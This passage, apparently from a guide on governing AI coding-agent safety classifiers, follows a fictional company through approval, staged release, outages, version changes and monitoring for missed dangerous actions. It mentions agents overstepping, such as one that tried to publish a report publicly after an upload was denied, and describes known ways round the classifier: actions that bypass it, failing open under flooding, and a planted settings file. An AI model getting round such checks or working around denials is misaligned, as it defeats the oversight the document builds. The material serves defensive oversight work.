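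Anthropic's current rules require an external review of its risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research on a large scale and the public version omits information a reader would need. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust also gained the power to request a review and to approve or reject the reviewer. The reviewer may publish criticism but can't stop a release. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the outcomes were safe.

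On 29 September 2026, six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives no auditor legal power to block a product and places no duty on a customer such as Ostrey.

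OpenAI has linked one programme to the accord. ITPro reports that the company signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will work with some of its internal models, data and monitoring systems. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

Much of what Apollo can publish depends on its contract with OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a clause that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits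 the conclusions.

Critics think this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

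Even with perfect access, these assessments would give Ostrey little information about its own classifier. They start with alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, but Ostrey needs to know what happens when its engineers ask an agent to tidy up old delivery records.

For a company that uses a classifier only on its own systems, the internal validator should therefore hold the veto, with the vendor's results and outside attack tests as evidence. The case for giving an outsider the veto is much stronger when the developer approves a classifier, because a mistake then affects thousands of customers at once, and few of them could detect it from the verdicts they receive.

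### When the vendor switches the classifier on

Suppose Ostrey uses Claude Code on the Team plan. In August, Anthropic gave a week's notice that auto mode would become the default, so companies had a week to learn of the change, test the classifier and decide whether to accept it. If Ostrey's administrator had already fixed a default, nothing would have changed. Otherwise, new sessions for engineers who hadn't set their own default would have started in auto mode without anyone at Ostrey approving it.

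Anthropic delayed the change for its Enterprise plan and for cloud platforms to give administrators time to review it, and promised to notify Enterprise administrators before making the switch. A company with 40 engineers needs that time at least as much as one with 4,000, because it has fewer people to do the review.

The short notice is defensible, because Anthropic's own study found that people clicking through prompts caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did. A long delay would have left many customers with the weaker safeguard. But the study's average doesn't describe a company where a second engineer reads every production change. Ostrey should set its own default in the central settings now, so that it decides when the next change takes effect.

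Responsibility can follow from what each party is able to see and change.

| Matter | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Model and built-in rules | Tests them, publishes both error rates and announces changes | Checks that the published tests resemble its own work |
| Default setting | Gives notice and a way to refuse | Makes and records its own choice |
| Company-specific rules | Explains how they combine with the built-in rules | Names its trusted destinations and its production systems |
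| High-stakes actions | States which ones the classifier should not decide alone | Keeps a person or a firm technical barrier in place |
| A wrong "allow" | Investigates the classifier and warns other customers | Repairs the damage and reports the case |

The row on company-specific rules is easy to neglect. According to Anthropic, auto mode by default treats a machine as sensitive if its name contains "prod" or "production". If Ostrey's main database server is called "atlas", only Ostrey can know that it is sensitive, and the classifier won't apply that protection until Ostrey names the server in the settings.

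Central settings also have gaps. A developer can't delete an administrator's rule, but can add a personal exception that overrides the organisation's ordinary block rules. These exceptions can't override the classifier's "hard deny" rules or the software's fixed deny rules. An administrator can also accidentally remove every built-in rule in a list of block rules by writing a new list without the marker that keeps the defaults. For hard denies, this removes the rule against sending data out of the company. Anthropic provides a command that prints the rules in effect, and Ostrey should keep its output with the test results.

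OpenAI applies stricter rules to its own use of Codex. Administrators require Codex to run in sandboxed modes, and staff can't override that requirement. The logs can record the user's prompts, the approval decisions and the results of each action, so an investigator can find out who or what allowed an action.

Anthropic's advice that users review high-stakes production changes themselves also affects who is responsible for mistakes. If Ostrey read that advice and still let auto mode approve production deletions, it would struggle to blame the vendor afterwards. But a developer that switches a classifier on for many customers knows that some will never read the last paragraph of the announcement, so it remains responsible for choosing safe built-in rules for them. Each company's legal liability depends on the contract and local law.

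### The evidence file

The executive should be able to read the main argument in about half an hour and open the details behind any number. OpenAI's framework asks for a similar file when a model is powerful enough to need safeguards. It lists the ways harm could happen, matches each with a safeguard, and reports how well the safeguards work, what risk remains and any limits of the evidence. Ostrey's file needs somewhat more:

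| Document | What it must contain | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Actions, systems, users, classifier version and settings | It covers "coding agents" in general |
| Pass marks | Each number, its basis and the date the directors set it | The date is later than the first test result |
| Results | Errors, number of cases and 95% intervals for each kind of action | It gives only percentages, or one overall score |
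| Outside reports | Who tested which version, for how long, with what access and who paid | It contains the vendor's summary but no details of the test |
| Privacy assessment | Data flows, safeguards and the officer's advice | The classifier has gained an input since the assessment |
| Known failures | Examples of dangerous actions the classifier allowed | There are none |
| Rollback plan | Who can switch the classifier off and what replaces it | Nobody has tried it |
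| Monitoring plan | What the company will measure and who must respond | It names a team instead of a person |

An empty list of known failures is suspicious because almost any serious test finds some. Examples of failures are also the quickest way for an executive to understand the classifier. "It let an agent delete a colleague's branch after the user said 'tidy this up'" is easier to grasp than a miss rate of 17%.

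### A safety case for Ostrey

These documents don't yet explain why anybody should believe the classifier is safe enough, but a *safety case* does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, which other safety-critical industries already use. When the document was published in September, they were still a goal, partly because new abilities in AI models make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was listing them among its new processes. Ostrey's argument can be complete because its problem is much smaller.

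A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to be proven false, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose the owner wants the classifier to allow or block actions in Ostrey's test systems. Each engineer has a separate set of these systems, containing only invented data. The actions rate as low risk for reversibility, reach and data sensitivity, but removing the permission prompt raises the review from light to standard. The main claim is that the classifier's mistakes there will cause at most 170 hours of lost work a year and no serious incident.

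| Smaller claim | Evidence (invented) | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in a test system can't affect production | Separate cloud account with no production passwords; hired attackers failed to cross over in 80 hours | One shared password |
| Engineers can rebuild a test system within an hour | 12 rehearsals, the slowest taking 40 minutes | Work that exists only on the test system |
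| Test systems hold no customer data | A scan of every system, and a manual check of 20 | An engineer who copies in real records |
| The classifier stops most dangerous actions | It blocked 50 of 60; Ostrey's engineers, shown the same actions as prompts, refused 15 | A different mix of requests |

The 170 hours come from the last row. The classifier missed 10 of 60 dangerous actions, or 17%. If half of Ostrey's 1,200 dangerous actions a year occur in test systems and each one that runs loses an hour, the expected loss is 100 hours a year. The 95% interval for the miss rate is about 8% to 29%, which gives roughly 50 to 170 hours.

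Writing out the argument shows that preventing a serious incident depends more on the separation from production than on the classifier. If the classifier stopped working altogether, Ostrey would lose 600 hours a year, or 15 for each engineer, but would still have no serious incident. Even a good classifier might not prevent one if the separation failed. The validator should therefore spend more time looking for shared passwords than recalculating the miss rate.

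The owner also wants the classifier to decide on deletions of production records. For these, the separation no longer applies and a rebuild takes hours, so safety depends almost entirely on the classifier. In the held-out test it missed 9 of 463 dangerous deletions, or 1.9% (interval 0.9% to 3.7%), when the plan had allowed 3. With 60 serious attempts a year, Ostrey should expect 1.2 incidents, and possibly 2.2, which is above the limit of one. One of the hired attackers also got a production deletion past the classifier after 31 hours of the retest.

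The owner argues that 1.2 is close to one, that better backups would reduce the harm, and that engineers who approve prompts without reading them would do far worse than the classifier. These points are fair, but on production the classifier would replace a second engineer who reads each command, and nobody has compared the two. The validator's veto stands for now, though the backups might well change the decision once somebody has rehearsed a restore.

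A safety case can also become advocacy, because its writer is looking for evidence that supports the claim. The "what would defeat it" column helps a little, and it helps more if the validator fills it in before reading the owner's evidence.

### Ostrey's decision

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 14 December 2026, by the chief operating officer |
| System | The vendor's classifier, in the version and settings frozen for the test |
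| Approved | Agents may create, change and delete systems in the test account, with the classifier deciding each action |
| Refused | The classifier may not approve the deletion of production records. Agents lose their delete rights there. An agent may draft the command, but a second engineer reads it and a person runs it |
| Not requested | Sending customer data to an outside service. A person keeps approving each new transfer |
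| Results | False blocks: 12 of 3,000 actions, 0.4% (0.2% to 0.7%); limit 0.8%. Unusable verdicts: 4 of 20,000, 0.02% (0.01% to 0.05%); limit 0.1%. Misses in test systems: 10 of 60. Misses on production deletions: 9 of 463, failed |
| Known failures | In 7 of the 10 misses in test systems, a vague request sounded like permission. Edits to project files skip the classifier |
| Residual risk accepted | 50 to 170 hours of rebuilding a year |
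| Conditions | No production passwords or customer data in the test account, with a weekly scan for both. A central deny rule covers known production deletion commands. Engineers receive an hour's training on what the classifier misses |
| Disagreement | The owner asked for production approval with better backups. The validator vetoed it and will review a new request after a rehearsed restore and a fresh test |
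| Who can stop it | The head of security or the engineer on call, without asking anyone |
| Expiry | 15 March 2027, or earlier if a change reopens the approval. Agents then become read-only in the test account until somebody renews it |

The approval expires after only three months because the vendor may change its product several times in that period. If the approval lapses, the agents become read-only. Bringing back permission prompts instead would make the test systems less safe, because Ostrey's engineers refused only a quarter of the dangerous actions they were asked to approve. Read-only agents are also inconvenient enough that the owner will remember to apply for a renewal.

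The refusal needs to be enforced by removing the agents' delete rights, with the deny rule only as a backup, because recording the refusal doesn't stop an agent from deleting anything.

### Signs of a nominal approval

An executive with a long evidence file can start signing by reflex, much as an engineer can with permission prompts. In both cases, the request looks routine, a colleague is waiting, and most previous requests were fine.

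Some signs that approval is only a formality appear in the records. For example, the executive approved the file an hour after it arrived, nobody has ever refused a request or attached a condition that took any effort or money to meet, or the company renews each approval on its expiry date without a new test. The entry for residual risk may be just the word "low", which nobody can check against events. A validator who has never found an error is probably not looking for errors.

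A short conversation can often show whether the chief operating officer made the approval decision herself. Someone could ask her to name one dangerous action that the classifier is known to allow and to explain why the company accepts that risk. If she can't answer without asking the classifier's owner, the owner effectively made the decision.

Ostrey can also test its approvers the way Anthropic tested people against auto mode. Once a year, the directors could have somebody plant a serious fault in a practice file, such as a pass mark dated after the results or a miss rate calculated from the wrong total. The reviewers would know that these exercises happen but not which file contains the fault. If they sign the faulty file, Ostrey should recheck its recent real approvals before relying on them further.

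## Staged release, outages and later changes

Ostrey's approval, which runs until 15 March 2027, lets the classifier decide what agents may do in the test account. If Ostrey switched it on for all 40 engineers at once, any fault the tests had missed would affect them all. A staged release starts with a few people and actions that are easy to repair, and expands only if the results are good.

### Ostrey's five stages

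In *shadow mode*, the classifier reads real actions and records its verdicts, but the software doesn't enforce them. The existing permission prompts still control which actions run. Ostrey starts on 4 January because two weeks that include Christmas would be a poor sample of ordinary work.

| Stage | What the classifier decides | Entry condition | Stop condition | Who must stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
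| Shadow mode, 4–17 January | Nothing | Signed approval; engineers know what the classifier reads | Passwords or customer data appear in the log | Head of security |
| Volunteers, 18–31 January | Creating and changing test systems, for 5 engineers | In shadow mode, at most 0.8% false blocks and 0.1% unusable verdicts | An agent affects anything outside the test account | Engineer on call |
| Low-consequence actions, 1–14 February | The same actions, for any engineer who turns the classifier on | All 5 volunteers still use it | More than 1% unusable verdicts for an hour | Engineer on call |
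| Wider use, 15 February–14 March | Deleting test systems as well | A new scan finds no production passwords or customer data in the test account | More than 14 hours of rebuilding in the four weeks | Head of security |
| Default, from 15 March | The same actions, with the classifier on in every new session | The chief operating officer renews the approval | Any of the conditions above | Head of security |

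The owner wants the release to go ahead, so she isn't in the last column. If the results don't meet the next stage's entry condition, Ostrey repeats the current stage.

The volunteer stage shows how people and agents react to blocks. It is far too small to measure misses, since five engineers' agents would attempt only about three dangerous actions in the test account in two weeks. Volunteers also tend to like new tools and forgive their faults. Ostrey should therefore persuade at least one engineer from the security team, which gets the most false blocks, to join.

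A count of blocks doesn't show whether they were right. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But most of those blocks could have been mistakes, so Ostrey has to ask its volunteers about each one.

Vendors usually stage a release by customer. Anthropic planned only a few days between auto mode's preview on the Team plan and its release to Enterprise and API customers. Staging by customer limits how many companies a fault reaches, but not how much damage it does at each one. A vendor with many customers can learn a lot in a few days. Ostrey needs longer stages because it sees a serious attempt only about once every six days.

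### What two weeks in shadow mode reveal

The classifier receives about 50,000 actions in two weeks and would block about 240 of them. Reviewing those 240 at three minutes each takes 12 hours, or six hours for each of Ostrey's two security reviewers. They should find that about 200 were legitimate and 40 were dangerous.

This is good evidence about false blocks. The rate is 200 in 50,000 actions, or 0.4%, with a 95% interval of about 0.35% to 0.46%. The approval test found 12 in 3,000, which gave a wider interval of 0.2% to 0.7%. The reviewers also learn what causes the false blocks. If 90 of the 200 are uploads to Ostrey's own code server, naming the server as trusted in the settings should prevent most of those 90 blocks. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes blocked uploads to a company's own repositories as one of the most common false positives.

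Shadow mode also shows how often the classifier responds late or not at all during ordinary traffic. Ostrey's limit of 0.1% allows 50 such failures in the two weeks.

Reviewers learn little about misses from shadow mode, because the misses are among the 49,760 actions the classifier would have allowed. Eight or nine of those actions are dangerous, and reading all 49,760 would take about 2,500 hours. If the reviewers spent another 12 hours on 240 randomly chosen allowed actions, they would have only about a 4% chance of finding a miss.

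A trial that doesn't enforce the classifier's blocks also can't show how an agent responds to being blocked. The agent carries on, and one bad plan may lead to several actions in a row that the classifier would have blocked.

The 40 dangerous actions are real, and engineers will probably approve most of them at the prompt. The reviewers should therefore check flagged deletions the same day, while a restore is still easy. They shouldn't show engineers the classifier's verdict until the engineers have decided, or Ostrey won't be able to compare the engineers' decisions with the classifier's.

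If a vendor's product has no shadow mode, Ostrey could replay recorded sessions in an isolated copy of its systems, although a replay wouldn't reveal delays and failures on live traffic.

### When no verdict arrives

The software around a classifier has four options when it gets no usable verdict. It can block the action, ask the classifier again, ask a person, or stop the session. Anthropic documents all four in Claude Code, which chooses between them according to the cause:

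| Cause | What Claude Code does | Does trying again help? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's model is overloaded, slow or unreachable | Denies the action and names the cause if it can | Often, after a few seconds |
| The classifier's answer is unreadable | Denies the action | Usually |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of earlier text in the conversation | Denies the action and tells the agent to continue with other tasks | No |
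| The conversation is too long for the classifier | Asks the user, or doesn't run the action if nobody is present | Only once the conversation is shorter |
| Another program changed the command after the review | Denies the action | Yes, because the changed command gets its own review |

The last row is needed because a company's own script might rewrite a command after the classifier has approved it, and the approval wouldn't cover the rewritten command.

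In some sessions, Anthropic's server reviews the agent's actions. If ten responses in a row come back without a verdict, auto mode stops the agent's turn. Before version 2.1.280, it denied each action immediately but never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep making requests that were bound to fail.

Some failures look temporary but aren't. If a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock and its account lacks access to the classifier's model, every check fails until someone grants access. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login caused auto mode to deny every checked action until the software renewed the login. Before version 2.1.225, a refusal by the separate safety filter gave the agent the same message as a genuine block and counted towards the limit at which auto mode pauses. Ostrey should therefore test the fallback by deliberately cutting the classifier's connection during the volunteer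 stage.

### Failing closed without driving users away

Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) records a fault that affected Claude Code on 25 February, a month before auto mode's release. The notice that Anthropic had resolved the fault came 2 hours and 24 minutes after the first notice of it, though not every request necessarily failed during that time.

Suppose Ostrey's classifier guarded all 100,000 of the company's monthly actions and returned nothing for 2.4 hours on a working day. With 160 working hours in a month, about 625 actions arrive each hour, so the outage would affect 1,500. If the software fails open, 1.5 dangerous actions run unchecked on average. On the earlier assumption that 5% of dangerous actions do serious harm, that means an average of 0.075 serious incidents. If it fails closed, there are no serious incidents, but 40 engineers can't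 use their agents for much of the outage, which spans 96 working hours between them.

Failing open would give attackers a simple way round the classifier. They could flood it with requests until it stopped answering, or plant a text so long that the conversation no longer fits. The average leaves out this risk, so a manager relying on those numbers alone might prefer to fail open. Failing closed may also be less disruptive than it looks. If the agent's model and the classifier run on the same service, one outage can stop both, leaving no actions to check.

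The more serious objection to failing closed is that users may switch the check off. If four of the 40 engineers did so after an outage and forgot to switch it back on for a month, 10,000 actions would run unchecked. About 10 of them would be dangerous, leading to an expected 0.5 serious incidents, nearly seven times as many as from failing open during the outage. Such behaviour is plausible, since Anthropic found that by August 62% of Claude Code users had at least once used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

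Ostrey should therefore fail closed but give its engineers an approved way to keep working. Its software could retry the classifier for two minutes, with longer pauses between attempts to avoid overloading it as it recovers. If the classifier is still unavailable, agents could only read files and search, unless an engineer approves an urgent action at a prompt. If nobody is present, the agent would stop. Each engineer would see at most about 16 prompts an hour. A prompt is a weak safeguard, but this one disappears when the classifier returns, whereas a setting that someone switched off may stay off.

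Asking again after a missing verdict doesn't give a dangerous action a second chance, as retrying after a denial does.

The message the agent gets matters too, because agents improvise when something fails. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. After a denial, OpenAI tells its agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. Ostrey's agents should get an equally clear instruction after a timeout to wait or do other work.

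### Which changes need a new test

The approval covers one version of the classifier with one set of settings, and both will change. Some changes are to the classifier's model, instructions, threshold, policy text or input. Others affect only the actions it has to judge, as when the agent gets a new model, tool or permission.

| Change | What Ostrey does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier gets a new model, new general instructions or new information in its input | Full retest | Any verdict could change |
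| The blocking threshold moves | Full retest | Both error rates change |
| The agent gains a tool or permission that makes a new kind of dangerous action possible | New rating, then the tests that rating requires | The old cases don't cover it |
| The agent gets a new model | Regression test and a new sample of its actions | The classifier is the same, but the requests differ |
| Someone adds a trusted destination, an exception or a sentence of policy | Regression test | The effect should be narrow, but may not be |
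| Someone adds a fixed deny rule or rewords the notice that engineers see | Record only | No additional action can get through |

A *regression test* reruns a fixed set of cases to find verdicts that have changed. Ostrey's set could have 300 cases, including dangerous actions the classifier previously blocked and routine requests it must still allow. A model can answer the same request differently on different days, so Ostrey should run the old version twice to learn how many verdicts change without an update. If the new version changes none of the 300 verdicts, the true share of changed verdicts on cases like these is probably below 1%, by the same 3/*n* rule as before. If the new version unexpectedly allows a dangerous action, Ostrey runs a full retest.

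Ostrey has to look at every changed verdict, because a total can hide lost lawful requests, as in the AuthorizationPairs test.

A threshold doesn't carry over to a new model, because the same score can mean something different. In the phishing tests by Bista and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave a score of 0.85, but GPT-4o never did. The researchers recommend freezing the updated model, collecting and scoring new legitimate cases, and recalculating the threshold before anyone uses it.

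Bista and colleagues also show why a new tool can cause trouble even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose Ostrey has set its threshold to block at most 0.8% of legitimate actions, and the mix of legitimate actions then changes. Let *ε* be the largest difference between the old and new mixes in the share of actions that fall into any one group. The false-block rate can then be as high as

0.8% + *ε*.

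If a new tool accounts for 3% of legitimate actions and those actions are unlike any the classifier has processed, *ε* is 3%. The false-block rate could then reach 3.8%, or about 3,800 false blocks a month instead of at most 800.

Vendors can change a policy in an ordinary update. Before version 2.1.211, auto mode's classifier allowed uploads only to the current branch, branches that Claude had created and, for routine uploads, the default branch. Since then, according to Anthropic, it has allowed uploads to any branch of the current repository, except those whose names mark them as live or published, such as "production". It still checks the content of each upload. A company that approved the old version approved a stricter policy than the new one. A fixed rule requiring a person's approval for every upload would still have applied after the update.

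### Pinning a version and rolling back

*Pinning* a version stops the software from updating itself, so Ostrey keeps using the version it tested. But pinning the program on engineers' computers doesn't necessarily freeze the classifier. If the vendor's server gives the verdict, the vendor could change the model or its instructions without Ostrey seeing a new version. Anthropic documents one setting that specifies the classifier's model and another that turns off server-side review, and Ostrey can include both in its tests. If the provider later withdraws the specified model, however, the classifier will stop returning verdicts.

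The policy text also needs pinning, because the marker that keeps Anthropic's built-in rules in a customer's list brings in any changes to them with each release. If Ostrey copies the rules into its own list instead, they stay fixed but miss later improvements. It may do this by accident, because Anthropic's set-up tool writes the list of trusted places without the marker. Codex's default policy is a public file, so Ostrey can compare versions line by line.

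*Rolling back* means returning to the last version that worked. Ostrey needs a copy of that version, its complete settings and somebody who has practised the switch. Claude Code's "reset" command is not a rollback, because it restores the built-in rules of the current release, which may not be the ones Ostrey tested. It also deletes the user's own classifier settings, but does not change the organisation's central settings.

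Rolling back to an older version also brings back its faults. Before version 2.1.207, auto mode's classifier accepted rules from a settings file inside the project folder, so an attacker could have added that file to a shared repository with an exception that allowed their attack. If version 2.1.207 had blocked too much ordinary work, rolling back would have restored this vulnerability. Ostrey should keep a list of versions it must never restore. If no safe version remains, its agents become read-only, as they do when the approval expires.

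Rolling back a faulty version doesn't undo the actions it allowed. If it ran for one working day, about 5,000 actions passed through it, and somebody has to search them for damage. The search is much faster if the log records which version gave each verdict.

### Approving changes in advance

Ostrey would soon ignore its own rules if every added destination needed the chief operating officer's signature. Anthropic suggests starting auto mode with its defaults, then adding the company's code repositories and main internal services, then its trusted domains and cloud storage, and adding the rest as blocks occur. The policy text would therefore change several times in the first weeks.

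Medical-device regulation offers a way to handle later changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many devices before sale, including software that analyses medical scans. A significant change normally needs another application. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer may submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will make them safely. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. For example, it might retrain the software on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it meets accuracy limits set in the plan.

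FDA guidance asks for three parts, which Ostrey could use for new trusted destinations:

| Part of the plan | Ostrey's version |
|---|---|
| Description of the changes | The owner may add internal servers that Ostrey controls, but no outside service |
| Method for making and testing them | A second engineer confirms who controls the server. The 300 cases run again, and the classifier must not allow any dangerous action it used to block |
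| Assessment of their effects | Fewer false blocks, but an agent could send the wrong data to the new server, so the plan excludes servers that outsiders can read |

The chief operating officer's approval of this plan would let the owner add a server the same afternoon. A new classifier model would still need a full retest and a new decision.

The comparison with medical devices fails in at least two ways. A manufacturer chooses when to change its device, while Ostrey receives many changes from its vendor and can't describe in advance changes it doesn't know about. A vendor could solve part of this by publishing its own plan that lists the kinds of change it may make without notice and the tests each must pass. The FDA is also an outside regulator with legal powers, whereas Ostrey would approve its own plan and check its own compliance.

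Attackers and blocked agents also adapt, unlike a scanner's images, so a test that was adequate when Ostrey wrote the plan may be too easy six months later. The plan should therefore expire when the approval does.

Advance approval can also hide a gradual loosening of the classifier. Each new destination is a small change made because someone complained about a block, but 20 of them could leave the classifier treating most of the network as trusted. OpenAI advises customers whose reviewer gets too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. Ostrey could do the same, and require a full retest after every tenth addition even if all ten passed their own tests.

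## Monitoring the classifier in use

Engineers notice at once when the classifier blocks their commands, and they can complain. When the classifier allows a dangerous action, the log shows an ordinary "allow" among thousands of correct ones. Ostrey will therefore hear about false blocks from its staff but will have to search for misses itself.

In the original example, the classifier decides all 100,000 of a month's actions and allows 99,517, including 17 dangerous ones. By the 3/*n* rule, reviewers would have to check about 17,600 randomly chosen allowed actions for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the dangerous ones. At three minutes each, that is 880 hours a month, or full-time work for more than five people. If the reviewers found exactly one, the true number of dangerous actions allowed that month could still be from 1 to about 30.

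Most organisations that monitor AI have trouble getting reliable labels for a system's real outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three NIST workshops, reports that these labels are often late, expensive or unavailable.

### Four ways to look for misses

| Method | What Ostrey learns | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
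| Sampling riskier actions more heavily | One or two real misses a month | Depends on a guess about which actions are risky | 30 hours a month |
| A slower second review | Perhaps 10 real misses a month | The second model may make the same mistakes | 25 hours a month, plus computing |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Perhaps 5 real misses a month | People report only what they notice | A few hours a month |
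| Planted test actions | Whether the classifier is getting worse | Planted actions may be easier than real ones | About 170 hours to write 1,000 cases, then a few hours a month |

**Sampling.** Suppose 14 of the 17 misses are among the 5,000 allowed actions that delete something, send data out or change permissions. If reviewers read 500 of those and 95 of the other 94,517, they have at least a 77% chance of finding a miss. To estimate the total, they count each miss they find as 10 in the risky group and about 995 in the larger group, because each record they read represents that many actions. The estimate will vary widely from month to month, since a single miss in the larger group would add almost 1,000. Ostrey should still sample that group, because some harmful actions look routine.

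A stronger model can review every allowed action overnight without delaying anyone. It can also check what happened next, such as a restore from backup an hour after a deletion. Suppose the classifier allowed about 100,000 harmless actions and 17 that it should have blocked. If the stronger model flags 0.5% of the harmless actions and 10 of the 17 misses, people have about 510 flags to check. The seven misses it overlooks could all be of one kind, because both models may mistake the same phrase for permission.

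When a security tool on an OpenAI employee's computer raises an alert, an AI triage agent reads the surrounding Codex logs. It passes its analysis to the security team, which separates expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from real problems. Reviewing only these logs takes less work than rereading all of them, but it finds the classifier's misses only when they trigger an alert.

**Reports.** A company needs to define what staff should report. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) offers voluntary definitions, written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) A *control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. A *near-miss* is an event that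 had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. The definition excludes actions that an attacker planted, because it counts them as instructed. Ostrey should include them, because its classifier is supposed to stop them too.

The three agencies also recommend a channel for reports from outsiders. Ostrey's mapping service, for example, might be the first to notice that it has received the wrong customer data. Reports take few resources to collect, but participants in NIST's workshops complained that organisations have little incentive to report incidents. They also expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. An increase in reports after a training session may therefore be a good sign, since it could mean that people are reporting a larger share of incidents.

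Ostrey can combine two of these methods to estimate how many misses neither has found. Suppose the second review finds 10 misses and staff report 5, with 3 on both lists. The second review found 3 of the 5 that staff reported, or 60%. If its 10 are also 60% of all the misses, there were about 17. The two methods found 12 of these, so about 5 remain unfound. Ecologists use this technique, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the same glaring cases tend to end up on both lists. If all 5 reported misses were on both lists, the estimated total would be only 10.

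### Planted test actions

To plant a test, Ostrey's software copies a recent session, adds a dangerous command that the agent never proposed, and sends the copy to the classifier. The software records the verdict and discards the command, so the command never runs even if the classifier allows it. The software must keep these tests out of the engineers' records and the ordinary block count. If a vendor's product can't accept copied sessions, Ostrey can run the tests in an isolated environment with the same version and settings.

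Suppose Ostrey draws 300 cases at random each month from a library of 1,000, and the classifier missed 10% of such cases when Ostrey approved it. The expected number of misses is 30. The standard deviation, which measures ordinary month-to-month variation, is

√(300 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 5.2.

About 95% of months should have between 20 and 40 misses. If the miss rate rises to 17%, the expected number is 51. At the old rate, chance alone would produce a count that high in only about one month in 8,000.

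If Ostrey investigates whenever a month has 41 or more misses, it gets a false alarm about once in three years and has a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 17% in the first month. It would usually overlook a smaller rise, such as one to 12%, at which only about one month in five reaches 41. Adding up three months makes such a rise easier to detect, since 109 or more misses in 900 would be unusual at 10% but would occur about half the time at 12%.

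Airports have tested their baggage screeners like this since at least 2005. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag and records whether the screener spots it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their baggage. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the added images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching a smuggled item.

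Screeners still detected a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the planted images. Buser and colleagues conclude that planted images can show changes over time, but that a 90% score on them doesn't mean a screener detects 90% of real threats. Ostrey should treat its 10% the same way and leave it out of the formula for serious incidents.

Scores on planted images also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. Ostrey's classifier won't remember old cases by itself, but its builders might tune it on any they see, so they shouldn't have access to the library.

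Unrealistic tests are another source of error. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from an airport to 83 screeners. Threats that lined up oddly with the rest of the bag were easier to spot. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The equivalent at Ostrey would be a command to wipe a database in a session about correcting a spelling mistake. Case writers should start from what the engineer asked for and have the agent go slightly too far, as real agents do.

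Planted copies go straight to the classifier, so they can't reveal actions that bypass it. To find these, Ostrey can tell an agent in the test account to delete an invented record and check whether the classifier receives the command. It can also leave decoys, such as a fake password that no legitimate task needs. The agencies' guidance suggests such "canaries" for detecting agents that have gone outside their bounds, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If an agent uses the fake password, the classifier has either missed a real action or been bypassed.

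### The monthly report

Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors in production, including approval and rejection rates, added delay, user overrides and frequently flagged commands. Those measures mostly show how much the reviewer interferes with work. Ostrey's report also needs measures of safety, and an explanation of what a change in each measure could mean. The usual values below are invented.

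| Measure | Usual value | A rise can mean | A fall can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block rate | 0.48% of actions | More dangerous requests, or a stricter classifier | Safer agents, or a weaker classifier |
| Overturned blocks | 20 of 24 contested | New work that the classifier misreads, or lenient reviewers | Fewer mistakes, or reviewers who side with the classifier out of habit |
| Unusable verdicts | 0.02% of actions | Outages, or conversations too long for the classifier | Better service, or software that now records them as blocks |
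| Delay | 95% of verdicts within 3 seconds | An overloaded service | A faster service, or a smaller model that reasons less |
| Planted-test misses | 30 of 300 | A weaker classifier, or harder new cases | A better classifier, or cases that its builders have seen |
| Actions that bypass the classifier | 8% of agents' changes | A new tool, or an allow rule that is too broad | Tighter rules, or a system log that has stopped recording |
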